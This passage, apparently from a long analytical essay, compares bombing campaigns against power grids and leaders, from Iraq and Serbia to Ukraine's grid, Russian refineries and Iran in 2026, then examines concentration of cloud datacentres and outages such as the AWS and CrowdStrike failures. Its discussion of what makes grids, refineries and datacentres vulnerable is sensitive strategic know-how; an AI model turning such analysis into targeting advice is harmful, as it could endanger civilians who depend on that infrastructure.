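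Iraq's grid recovered faster than outsiders had predicted, even without foreign help. They had expected repairs to Baghdad's main power station to take two years, but by mid-1992 it was reportedly producing 90% of its old output. Iraq had built nearly twice the capacity it needed, which helped. The attack's planners had also meant to avoid the kinds of damage that take longest to repair, although their written guidance did not reach every unit until February. Iraq had a government throughout, but for months it failed to provide safe water.

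### Serbia in 1999

The air campaign against Iraq became the template for American operations over Bosnia and Serbia, according to the foreword to Davis's official history. NATO began bombing Serbia on 24 March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians. General Michael Short, who commanded the allied air forces, ordered them to "go for the head of the snake", the political scientist Robert Pape writes in *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004).

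On 2 May NATO attacked the grid with weapons that did little permanent damage. About 70% of Serbia lost power, but engineers restored most of the supply within a day or two. In late May NATO switched to ordinary bombs, which caused longer power cuts and interrupted Belgrade's water supply. Milošević accepted terms on 3 June, and the bombing stopped a week later.

The first blackout evidently didn't persuade Milošević, because he held out for another month. The later ones may have helped, but several other things changed in the same few weeks. Russia, his most important backer, began pressing him to settle. NATO governments were talking more openly about a ground invasion, but they also dropped a demand that their troops be free to move throughout Serbia. Milošević probably weighed all of this together with the prospect of heavier bombing, and we can't tell from the timing alone which factor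 mattered most.

### Pape's case against decapitation

*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) had already tested ideas like Warden's against more than thirty air campaigns. It argued that bombing makes an enemy give way when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, and that attacks on the economy, the people or the leaders do not work because they leave the enemy's army able to win.

He explains the results of the two bombing campaigns against North Vietnam by how many supplies the communist forces needed. From 1965 to 1968 the communists in the South mostly fought as guerrillas and needed few, so bombers had little to stop. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery, which use far more fuel and ammunition. American bombing and the mining of North Vietnam's ports helped to defeat the invasion, and its government signed a peace agreement in January 1973. But the United States also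 made concessions, such as letting North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and North Vietnam won the war two years later.

The history of attacks on power grids at least partly supports Pape. Griffith adds the case of North Korea, where American aircraft destroyed eleven of thirteen generating plants in June 1952. China and the Soviet Union sent technicians and supplies, and the war continued for another year.

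| Attack on the grid | Generating capacity lost | What happened next | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1952 | about 90% | armistice after 13 months | stalemate at the front |
| North Vietnam, 1967 | 85% | no settlement | few |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | almost 90% | agreement in January 1973 | failed invasion, mined ports |
| Iraq, 1991 | about 88% | ceasefire after six weeks | defeat of the army in Kuwait |
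| Serbia, 1999 | unclear; about 70% of the country lost power on 2 May | settlement after a month | Russian pressure, threat of invasion |

The grid failed in every case, but the war ended soon afterwards only where the government also faced military defeat, the threat of invasion or the loss of an ally. Serbia fits Pape's argument least, because its army in Kosovo was still largely intact when Milošević settled. The threat of invasion could explain why he settled, but it is hard to know how seriously he took it.

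Warden answers that armies are only a means to an end, and that Iraq's leaders had great trouble directing the war once their communications were damaged. He also believed that poor communications make rebellion easier under an unpopular ruler. Kurds and Shia Muslims did rise against Saddam straight after the war, but his army had just lost in Kuwait, and he had enough troops left to crush them.

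Warden told Gautam, in *Interview with John Warden*, that he first devised the rings to explain what air power does for a nation, and that they later became a tool for choosing targets. They help planners check for anything they have overlooked. But putting leaders at the centre of a diagram doesn't show that a state will stop working without its leaders.

Other supporters of strategic bombing say it is unfair to judge attacks on one kind of target alone, because attacks on several kinds may have more effect together than they would separately. Griffith looked for such combined effects in North Vietnam but found no evidence that losing electricity had weakened its air defences, strained its fuel supply or reduced its imports. A writer for War on the Rocks, a defence website, criticises Warden on different grounds, arguing that long campaigns against supplies have a better record than attempts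 at one decisive blow.

A better objection to Pape is that nobody had really tested decapitation. The campaigns against Iraq and Serbia did not kill either country's leader, and the US president had ruled out making this an open aim in Iraq. The campaigns show that it was hard to kill or isolate a leader from the air, but they are much weaker evidence of what a state would do after losing one, as Iran did in 2026. In 2004 Pape still argued that decapitation alone did not work. He thought precise weapons had made it easier to destroy an army from the air if ground forces kept it in place.

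### Who loses power when a grid fails

The air force's own study of the December 1972 raids on North Vietnam, which Griffith quotes, advised against trying to cut off a country's electricity completely. Its reason was that every critical military and government body has another source of power. A headquarters needs little power compared with a city, so a few generators and a tank of diesel can keep it running. If part of the grid survives, the government can also reserve it for the armed forces.

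Running a whole city's pumps, hospitals and sewage works this way is much harder, so civilians lose power first and usually wait longest to get it back. The more electricity they used before, the more they suffer. A journalist who visited Hanoi during the war observed that people there had lived by candles and oil lamps for years. In Iraq, which was richer and more urban, a similar percentage loss of generating capacity led to epidemics.

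Griffith concluded that attacking a grid makes military sense only in a long war against a country that produces its own weapons and can't get them elsewhere. Germany in 1944 nearly fit this description. North Korea and North Vietnam had allies to supply them, and Iraq's war ended long before lost production could matter.

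## Attacks on power, fuel and leaders in Ukraine, Russia and Iran, 2022 to 2026

Russia's war on Ukraine meets most of Griffith's conditions. It has lasted since February 2022, and Ukraine makes many of its own weapons, though it also gets weapons, parts, fuel and electricity from abroad. Russia began its campaign against the power system in October 2022 and has resumed it every winter since. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites the Ukrainian energy ministry's count of nearly 6,000 attacks on the energy system by February 2026.

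### Ukraine's power system, winter by winter

Before 2022, according to the IEA, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of dispatchable capacity, meaning power stations whose output operators can raise when people need more electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Ukraine lost 19 GW in the first year of the war, including almost 6 GW when Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022.

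Green Deal Ukraina, an energy research group, has listed Russia's main targets in the first four winters. The table shows them alongside Ukraine's capacity and the length of the power cuts.

| Winter | Main targets | Dispatchable capacity | Power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | high-voltage substations | about 19 GW after a year of war | 4 to 8 hours a day in Kyiv in late 2022 |
| 2023/24 | thermal and hydroelectric stations | about 12 GW after the attacks of spring 2024 | rolling cuts in summer 2024 |
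| 2024/25 | thermal and hydroelectric stations | over 15 GW before the winter | no regular cuts |
| 2025/26 | gas production, heat and power plants, local substations | 17.6 GW expected before the winter, about 9 GW then damaged or destroyed | over 24 hours at a time in places |
| 2026/27, to early December | power stations, substations, links between regions | about 12 GW in August | up to 16 hours a day, and all day in places |

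In the first winter, Russia aimed at the substations that pass electricity from power stations to cities. 虎嗅网's *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), an article on a Chinese business website, reports that the power cuts affected 30 to 40% of the country at their worst. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, which takes a long time, so repair crews brought in mobile ones and made temporary connections.

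Russia shifted its attacks to Ukraine's power stations in spring 2024. Crews restored about 3 GW before the next winter, which the research organisation DiXi Group said was enough to spare the country regular power cuts. The IEA expected further repairs to bring the total to 17.6 GW a year later. Attacks in the winter of 2025/26 then undid several years of repairs.

Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, said in August 2026 that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80% of Ukraine's generating capacity. IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* reports that he was counting from a starting capacity of 54 GW, which presumably includes solar and wind farms. In August, 12 GW remained, so the loss is about two-thirds if measured from the IEA's figure of 38 GW.

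The winter of 2025/26 was the worst of the war up to then, partly because Russia also disrupted district heating, which pipes hot water from central plants to apartment buildings. OSW reports that on several occasions about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment buildings lost their heating for days, affecting some two million people. In early February an attack destroyed the Darnytska heat and power plant, and about 1,100 buildings permanently lost their heat supply. Temperatures in many apartments fell to 12°C. Workers drained the old pipes to stop them freezing, and many pipes burst when hot water returned.

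Even so, the national grid didn't collapse. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) still called it highly vulnerable because so few dispatchable plants were left. Nine nuclear reactors, totalling 7.7 GW, kept running. Russia avoided hitting the nuclear plants directly but attacked the substations that connect them to the grid.

Imports from Ukraine's western neighbours covered about a fifth of its electricity use that winter. They rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November to 1.26 million in February. February's imports averaged almost 1.9 GW, and the connections could carry 2.45 GW at most. Hungary supplied nearly half of that month's imports. The Hungarian and Slovak governments threatened to cut off Ukraine's electricity imports in a dispute over Russian oil, but neither restricted normal sales.

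Small power plants helped too. Companies connected 1.5 GW of small gas-fired plants in 2024 and 2025, and the IEA notes that many small plants are harder and costlier to attack than a few large ones. The government planned to repair 4 GW and add another 1.5 GW of small plants before the winter of 2026/27, but it fell short. Бондаренко (2026), in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет*, reports that a former head of Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, called the programme a failure in practice, although renewable generation had grown. Solar panels produce nothing on winter evenings, when demand is highest.

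### Missiles, repairs and the autumn of 2026

How long a repair takes depends largely on the weapon. OSW says that drones seldom carry enough explosive to destroy a large installation, and that crews can usually fix the damage within about twelve hours. A ballistic missile can wreck a power station. Ukraine's only weapon against ballistic missiles is the American PAC-3 interceptor, of which it had received about 650 since 2022. In the first two weeks of the war in Iran, the United States and its partners fired more PAC-3s than manufacturers can produce in a year (620). Ukraine therefore faced the next winter with little prospect of replacing the interceptors it used.

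Concrete shelters are a partial alternative. At the end of October 2026 Shmyhal told parliament that 235 transformers had a second level of protection and that a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once, according to ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (2026). He had an interest in saying that the shelters worked. Only a third of transformers were shielded, according to Mukhina's *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026).

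The heaviest attack on Ukraine's energy system so far in 2026 came on 3 November. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that Russia used 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles, by Ukraine's count. Three thermal power stations owned by DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, stopped generating. Five days later, another attack left 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region without electricity, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

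By mid-November, repairs around Kyiv were taking four days. Mukhina reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* that new strikes were damaging equipment before crews had finished repairing it. *Ukraine's grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country* (Zoria, 2026) reports that on 13 November power cuts were longest in the east. In the last week of the month, cuts reached 16 hours a day in some places, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026).

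The two governments count the damage differently. Shakhova's *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September* (2026) reports that Shmyhal counted over 350 attacks by 30 October and said Ukraine had lost about 350 of the 800 damaged pieces of equipment outright. Lenta.ru's *Удары ВС России по инфраструктуре Украины* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry claimed to have hit at least 80 energy sites over the whole autumn. Both could be right, since one substation contains many pieces of equipment and Russia often hits the same place several times.

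DiXi Group expects electricity shortages in Ukraine until the end of March 2027 even if Russia makes no more large attacks. Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026) reports the group's forecast that Ukraine will be unable to supply 11 to 12% of the electricity it needs over the winter, and that the gap could reach 6.7 GW at peak times. The group expects supply to fall short in more than two-thirds of the winter's hours, or about 16 hours a day on average.

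### Why arms production grew during the blackouts

Ukraine's arms industry grew throughout these years. By official figures, its capacity rose from about $1 billion worth of weapons a year in 2022 to $35 billion in 2025. It made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and meant for the front. These figures need some of the caution that historians apply to Speer's index, because the starting point was very low and the dollar values measure what factories could make if someone paid for it. The government never had enough money to buy it all.

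But the growth was real, and the refinery strikes of November 2026 are good evidence that it lasted through the blackouts. Ukraine was still launching large waves of long-range drones while parts of the country had no electricity all day.

Production of small drones is hard to disrupt, largely because it needs little power and little heavy equipment. Twenty people assembling them need light, heating, soldering irons, 3D printers and computers, which together might draw 10 kilowatts. That is about as much as five electric kettles, and a small diesel generator can supply it. Hundreds of firms make drones or their parts, many of them in ordinary workshops that are hard to find and quick to move. A drone maker can put most of its equipment in a van, whereas Kessler's dispersal of bearing production in 1943 needed new buildings and heavy machine tools.

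Rationing also protects factories that the government considers essential. Suppose Ukraine needs 18 GW on a January day and has 11, which is roughly what 虎嗅网 reports for January 2026. If hospitals, waterworks, railways and arms plants take 6 GW and never lose power, the other users need 12 GW but must share 5, so they get electricity for ten hours a day. A household in Kyiv can therefore spend most of the day without power while a missile factory in the same city works normally.

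Ukraine also relied on supplies from abroad. Its drones have depended heavily on motors, batteries and electronics from China. European governments help to pay for weapons made in Ukraine, a practice Denmark began in 2024 by buying Ukrainian howitzers for the Ukrainian army. Allies also send the weapons that need the most heavy industry to make, such as tanks and air-defence missiles. Ukraine's own heavy industry shrank badly, with steel output falling from about 21 million tonnes in 2021 to under 8 million in 2024, mainly because Russia had captured or wrecked the steelworks of Mariupol.

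Fuel is an even clearer case. OSW reports that Ukraine's only working refinery, at Kremenchuk, suffered serious damage in April 2022 and probably closed for good in June 2025. Russia also destroyed fuel depots across the country, so traders could not build up large reserves. Yet Ukraine imported 8.2 million tonnes of petrol and diesel in 2025, 8% more than the year before. Like North Vietnam, it relied on foreign refineries that its enemy could not bomb, and it bought from so many countries that losing any one of the smaller suppliers would have mattered little. Monthly imports approached a million tonnes at the height of the winter, apparently because people were running generators.

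The blackouts still raised the arms industry's costs. Generators are expensive to run, and the price of diesel at Ukrainian filling stations rose 35% in March 2026, after the war in Iran began. Nobody has measured how much more Ukraine would have built with steady electricity.

### Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries

Ukraine began regular long-range drone attacks on Russian oil refineries in early 2024. Reuters calculated that the attacks had put about 14% of Russia's refining capacity out of use by the end of March. Quick repairs reduced that to about 10% by mid-April. The figure was about 17% in August 2025, after a heavier series of raids.

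The attacks of 2026 have done far more damage. In the summer Ukraine repeatedly sent large groups of drones at the same refineries because a drone can force a refinery to stop for repairs but can't destroy it, as IntelliNews explains. Some analysts estimated that the attacks cost Ukraine $1 billion a month and doubted that it could keep paying for them. By then Russia was short of fuel. An energy ceasefire announced by President Trump gave Russia time to rebuild stocks, but the ceasefire collapsed, and Ukraine resumed its attacks in late October.

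Figures for the following weeks vary a good deal:

| Date reported | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | share of national capacity at the refineries hit | about 30% |
| 16 November | capacity out of use, according to President Zelensky | 55% |
| 18 November | fall in daily refining since late October | 45% |
| 2 December | fall in petrol output, November compared with October | 24% |

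The first figure comes from Meduza's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting, and Zelensky's comes from YAC News' *Ukraine strikes 11 Russian refineries in 18 days* (2026). Reuters got its figures from unnamed people in the oil industry. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) adds that the number of large refineries disrupted or shut rose from nine to 15, out of 35, in about a week.

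Converting the figures to tonnes resolves most of the disagreement. Russia can refine 930,000 tonnes of crude oil a day. It was refining about 700,000 at the end of October and about 400,000 by the middle of November, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Refinery Processing Falls 45% After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). This was a fall of a little over 40%, close to the 45% that Reuters's sources gave. It left 57% of total capacity idle, which is close to Zelensky's figure. He attributed all of the idle capacity to the strikes, but about a quarter of total capacity had already been idle before the new wave began, for reasons that probably included earlier damage and ordinary maintenance.

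Petrol output fell less, by 24%, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). That figure averages the whole month, including the first days, when fewer refineries had stopped. By late November refining was at its lowest level in more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg data in NV's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026). A few days later RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*, also citing Bloomberg, reported the lowest level since the late 1990s. Russia, one of the world's largest oil producers, was importing fuel.

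Repairs take longer than they would in peacetime because Western companies designed much of the equipment that Russian refineries installed after the 1990s, and sanctions stop them from supplying parts or engineers. In January 2024, before the drone campaign had got going, a breakdown shut a petrol-making unit at a large refinery near Nizhny Novgorod, and its owner, Lukoil, struggled to get it repaired without the original supplier. Russian engineers can still restart many damaged plants within weeks, as they did in spring 2024. They have had much more trouble when drones strike again before they have finished. Repeated attacks during repairs also put Germany's synthetic fuel plants out of action in 1944.

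### What the fuel shortage has done to Russia's war

Drivers felt the shortage first because Russia makes only slightly more petrol than it uses. Before the campaign, however, it made roughly twice as much diesel as it needed and exported the rest. If diesel output fell by 45% along with refining, production would drop to about 1.1 times domestic need (2 × 0.55). Russia could, in principle, still supply its army, farms and railways by giving up nearly all its diesel exports. Losing one more large refinery, or a cold spell, could turn that narrow surplus into a shortage.

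Voloshin (2026), in *Hitting diesel*, expects this to happen during the winter, once the stocks from the ceasefire have run out. He thinks road freight and shops will suffer most. Only months earlier, the Russian government had said it had enough diesel to resume exports, including to the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports that some regions were already short of fuel, and that Ukrainian strikes on ports had also limited exports. YAC News reported that the state oil company Rosneft was rationing fuel.

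There is much less evidence of an effect on the armed forces. Russia kept up its missile and drone attacks throughout November, but that is little evidence of how much fuel its trucks and tanks have, and the army would be the last user to go short. Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months in 1944, and Russia's heaviest losses had come only about five weeks before early December, so it is too soon to expect a similar result at the front. If the shortage affects arms factories, it will probably be by delaying deliveries, since few factories run on petrol or diesel.

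### Iran after the death of its leader

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the war. He had led the country since 1989 and had the final word on the armed forces, the courts and foreign policy. No air campaign described so far, including those against Iraq and Serbia, had killed the head of an enemy state, so Iran is the first case here that tests Warden's theory about the innermost ring.

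When the post of leader falls vacant, Article 111 of Iran's constitution gives its powers to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric until the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, picks a successor. Such a council took over, and in March the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

Iran's military also had some experience of replacing its commanders. On the first day of Israel's attack in June 2025, strikes killed the chief of the armed forces and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missile programme. Iran named replacements and fired missiles at Israel that evening. The Guards had reorganised into provincial commands in 2008, partly so that units could fight on if they lost contact with Tehran.

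After Khamenei's death, Iran went on launching missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies in the Gulf, and some of them hit datacentres. According to OSW, defenders fired more than a year's production of PAC-3 interceptors in 14 days. Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas passes, so it evidently still had a government that could use its strongest means of pressure. By 25 March, almost four weeks after Khamenei's death, imported gas in Ukraine cost 49% more than at the start of the month.

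This counts against the idea that a state stops working when its leader dies. It is weaker evidence on whether killing a leader changes a government's policy, because heavy bombing continued at the same time and the successor might have had many reasons to fight on or settle. Khamenei was also 86, and Iranian officials had been discussing the succession for years. The death of a younger dictator who had let nobody prepare to replace him might cause more confusion.

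The early launches are almost no help in judging the damage to Iranian industry, because Iran was firing weapons it had made before the war. Satellite pictures can show which buildings burned but not what the machines inside still produce. Nobody has been able to inspect Iranian factories and their records as the United States Strategic Bombing Survey did in Germany. For now, any government's figure for the share of Iranian industry it has destroyed is a claim about damaged buildings and a poor guide to lost output.

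### How the three countries absorbed their losses

| | Ukraine's electricity | Russia's fuel | Iran's leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | large before 2022, none on winter evenings by 2026 | some idle refineries and a big diesel surplus | deputies and a temporary council |
| Substitution | imports, generators, small power plants | fuel from abroad, cuts in exports | a successor chosen under existing rules |
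| Buffer stocks | a few batteries, and fuel for generators | fuel stored during the ceasefire | missiles and drones made before the war |
| Repair time | hours or days after most drone strikes, much longer for a wrecked power station | weeks or months, restarting after each new strike | interim council at once, new leader in March |

Iran was the quickest to replace what it lost, because a state can promote someone to a dead leader's job within hours but can't replace a power station that fast. Ukraine and Russia both lost equipment that takes months to replace, and both coped fairly well until the attacker began to strike again before crews could finish repairs.

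Whether imports can replace lost fuel depends partly on the size of the loss. Ukraine could import all its refined fuel because it needed only about 22,000 tonnes a day. Russia lost around 300,000 tonnes a day of refining in under three weeks. Roughly half of each tonne of crude becomes petrol or diesel, so the missing fuel came to about 150,000 tonnes a day, nearly seven times Ukraine's total imports. Russia had been exporting much of this fuel and doesn't need to replace that share, but it would struggle to buy even a third of the missing amount because of sanctions on its trade and drone attacks on its ports.

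Electricity is harder to import than fuel, because it can only arrive through power lines of fixed capacity. Ukraine plans to add 1.5 GW of connections with Romania, Poland and Slovakia over the two years from spring 2026. Even if all of them had been ready by December, they would have closed less than a quarter of the 6.7 GW gap that DiXi Group forecasts for peak hours. Савенко (2026), in *Большинство областей Украины вошли в зиму с графиками отключений*, reports that most Ukrainian regions had scheduled power cuts on 5 December, before the coldest months of winter.

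## Reliance on datacentres and what accidents showed, 2006 to 2025

Computing is easier to import than electricity. A Ukrainian ministry can run its software on servers in Ireland if its internet links work and it copied its data abroad in time. Few organisations worked this way before 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power by the hour. Until then, a bank or ministry that needed more servers usually bought them and found a room for them.

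Small firms rented first, because they could start without buying anything. Large ones followed, partly because a cloud company can afford more engineers and security staff than a hospital can. When worldwide cloud revenue passed $6 billion a quarter in the mid-2010s, four companies already took well over half of it, according to Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $168 billion (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

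Organisations' own server rooms fell from 56% of the world's datacentre capacity in 2018 to 32% at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. "Hyperscale" companies, the largest cloud and internet firms, had 48%. The rest was in buildings where many customers rent space.

### How concentrated computing has become

| Measure | Share of world total | Date |
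|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google, cloud spending | 61% | third quarter of 2026 |
| The same three companies, hyperscale capacity | 57% | August 2026 |
| Five US companies, AI compute | 71% | end of 2025 |
| United States, hyperscale capacity | 54% | end of 2024 |
| United States, AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | October 2026 |
| China, AI compute added since 2022 | about 10% | October 2026 |

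The spending figures come from Haranas. The capacity figures come from Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) and *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives the five companies' share, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the national shares of AI compute.

Ownership matters because a faulty update can spread to every datacentre a company runs, on any continent. A missile damages one building, whoever owns it, so location matters in a physical attack. Synergy Research Group found that hyperscale capacity is clustered, with 60% of it in twenty metropolitan areas, US states and similar markets, 15 of which are in the United States.

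These figures overstate how much would stop if the biggest companies failed. Hyperscale firms own about 48% of all capacity, and the three largest own 57% of that, or roughly 27% of the total. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate that in 2025 organisations still ran 36% of their work on their own machines and the same share in the cloud. But these are world averages, and a small state may get nearly all its cloud services from one or two regions.

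### What armed forces run in the cloud

In December 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* points out that this military cloud depends on the same commercial servers and power supplies as industry. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, argues that the United States has no clear military doctrine for relying on infrastructure that private companies own and run.

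The cloud suits work that combines records from many places and can wait a few minutes or hours. Supply staff use it to track spare parts, analysts to search satellite and drone images, and headquarters to compare plans.

Weapons have to work when communications fail, so they carry their own computers. A destroyer's radar and missiles run on computers on board, and a tank's gun sight or an aircraft's flight controls would keep working if a datacentre were lost. Secret work runs on networks kept apart from the public internet. Those networks also use datacentres, some of them operated by cloud companies, so the separation helps against a fault in the public cloud but not against a missile strike on the datacentres themselves.

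Even a weapon with its own computers can depend on a central system for maintenance. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, warned that data from all American F-35 fighters passed through one central point with no backup, and that a failure there could ground the fleet. Officials replied that the aircraft could fly for about 30 days without it, which is like the pump factory having a month of buffer stock.

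Armed forces can also concentrate their computing without using a commercial cloud. According to Rough, South Korea moved more than a thousand army, navy, air force and ministry systems into its own defence datacentre, from which North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files in 2016.

### The fire at South Korea's government datacentre

South Korea's National Information Resources Service ran computers for central ministries and local governments, many of them at its headquarters in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room there while workers were moving backup batteries. State auditors later blamed illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, a poor first response and weak backup and recovery arrangements, as 김 (2026) reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

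The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. About 85% of those 647 systems were therefore undamaged. Officials later raised the number of stopped systems to 709.

| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Systems affected, as then counted |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | over 60 | 647 |
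| 2 October | 110 | 647 |
| 23 October | 450 | 709 |

The main government portal and post office banking were among the services restored early (W.Media 2025, *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery*). But several days after the fire, only 20 of the 36 services in the government's top category were working (Asia News Network, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The October figures come from Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* and W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

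Recovery was slow even though most of the destroyed systems had backups. A backup is only a copy of the data, so somebody still has to find servers, install the software and load the copy. A disaster recovery system is a second set of machines ready to take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 destroyed systems had one for its servers, and that 4.3% of systems across the whole site did, which would be about 28 of the 647. In 2022, after a fire at a private datacentre stopped the messaging app KakaoTalk, the agency's director said the agency could restore its own services within three hours.

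One of the destroyed systems, G-Drive, where officials stored their working documents, held 858 terabytes and had no backup. Asia Business Daily reported that about 191,000 people in 74 agencies lost files. Officials said the system's large capacity and low performance made external backup impossible. That is a weak excuse, since 858 terabytes would fit on fewer than 30 of the largest hard disks then on sale.

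South Korea's government kept working in the meantime. Local offices took applications over the counter, and ministries whose websites were down posted notices on the country's big commercial sites. Private banks, phone networks and the power grid kept running because they had their own computers.

### The AWS outage in Virginia

The AWS outage of October 2025 destroyed no equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the domain name system, which programs use to look up a machine's numerical address by name. In its Northern Virginia region, AWS used three copies of a program, each in a different availability zone, to update the addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on.

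Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one copy of the software that managed DynamoDB's addresses was running late and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted it. DynamoDB now had no addresses, so nothing could make a new connection to it, although its servers were still working. Running three copies in three zones protected against the loss of a building, but two of the copies caused this failure by interfering with each other.

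Engineers restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours, but the region took almost twelve more hours to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to them, and when it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, its requests expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic checks wrongly reported healthy machines as faulty, and these were taken out of service until engineers switched off automatic failover.

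Servers that were already running stayed up throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones until early afternoon. The pensions office that paid for nine servers instead of six would have been better placed than one that planned to start replacements, but it could still have gone offline if its software needed DynamoDB.

ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which measured the disruption from outside AWS, says that it lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes of more than 6.5 million website outages, but that number probably comes from Downdetector, which had received about 6.5 million user reports of problems. If many people reported a problem with the same app, each report would count separately.

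### The CrowdStrike failure

The largest of the three accidents began with a faulty software file, not at a datacentre. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file that made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1% of those running Windows.

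Hospitals postponed operations, many English family doctors lost access to patient records, and airlines grounded flights. Phones, Apple computers and the great majority of Windows machines kept working. The damage was out of proportion to the number of failed machines because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations, which had installed the software on the computers they most wanted to protect.

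Many of the crashed machines could not go online to receive a correction, so someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike said that 97% were back after six days. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system couldn't catch up with the backlog of changes.

### How analysts estimated the losses

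Nobody adds up actual losses after an outage, since most companies never publish them. Analysts usually estimate them with something like this:

loss = revenue per hour × hours of outage × share of sales that need the system × share of those sales never recovered

A retailer that earns $1 million an hour and makes 40% of its sales online would lose $3 million in sales during a 15-hour outage if half of the blocked customers came back the next day (1 × 15 × 0.4 × 0.5), and $6 million if none did. Extra costs such as overtime and refunds would add to the loss. The share of customers who come back is mostly guesswork and depends on the business, because people postpone buying a sofa but not a taxi ride.

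Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It combined data on which companies used the software with estimates of what an outage costs in each industry. Such averages can be very inaccurate for a single firm. Parametrix estimated the combined cost to six airlines at about $860 million, but Delta alone put its cost at $500 million.

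The 500 companies had revenue of about $18.8 trillion a year, so $5.4 billion equalled about two and a half hours of their sales. For the AWS outage, Parametrix estimated a direct loss to American companies of $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, another analytics firm, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Insurance often pays only when an outage outlasts a waiting period of eight hours or more, so a small error in estimating how long customers were offline can change the total greatly.

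All these figures cover a few hours or days in an economy that was otherwise working normally. Scaling them up to a month would ignore how people would adapt and the damage that builds up once stocks and cash run out.

### Dependence that shows only in a failure

An undamaged website can stop working because of an outage in a service its owner hardly thinks about. Customers can't sign in if the login service is down, or pay if the payment company is down. Without the domain name system, their computers can't find the site at all.

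The Virginia outage spread to other parts of the world, showing that an organisation with servers on three continents can still depend on one region for permission to use them. For an hour and a half, some customers could not log in to AWS's control panel, even for regions that were working normally. In every region, customers of one AWS database service had trouble because it looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned, but a component there returned wrong answers and locked out legitimate users.

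Recovery plans also depended on systems that had failed. Akamai observes that some customers had written instructions for moving their work by hand, but the instructions relied on AWS tools that were down. Akamai sells competing services, but AWS's own timeline supports the point. After the CrowdStrike failure, many companies needed recovery keys to unlock encrypted disks, and some had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. When Facebook disconnected itself from the internet in October 2021, the fault also disabled internal tools that its engineers needed for the repair, and the company was offline for about six hours.

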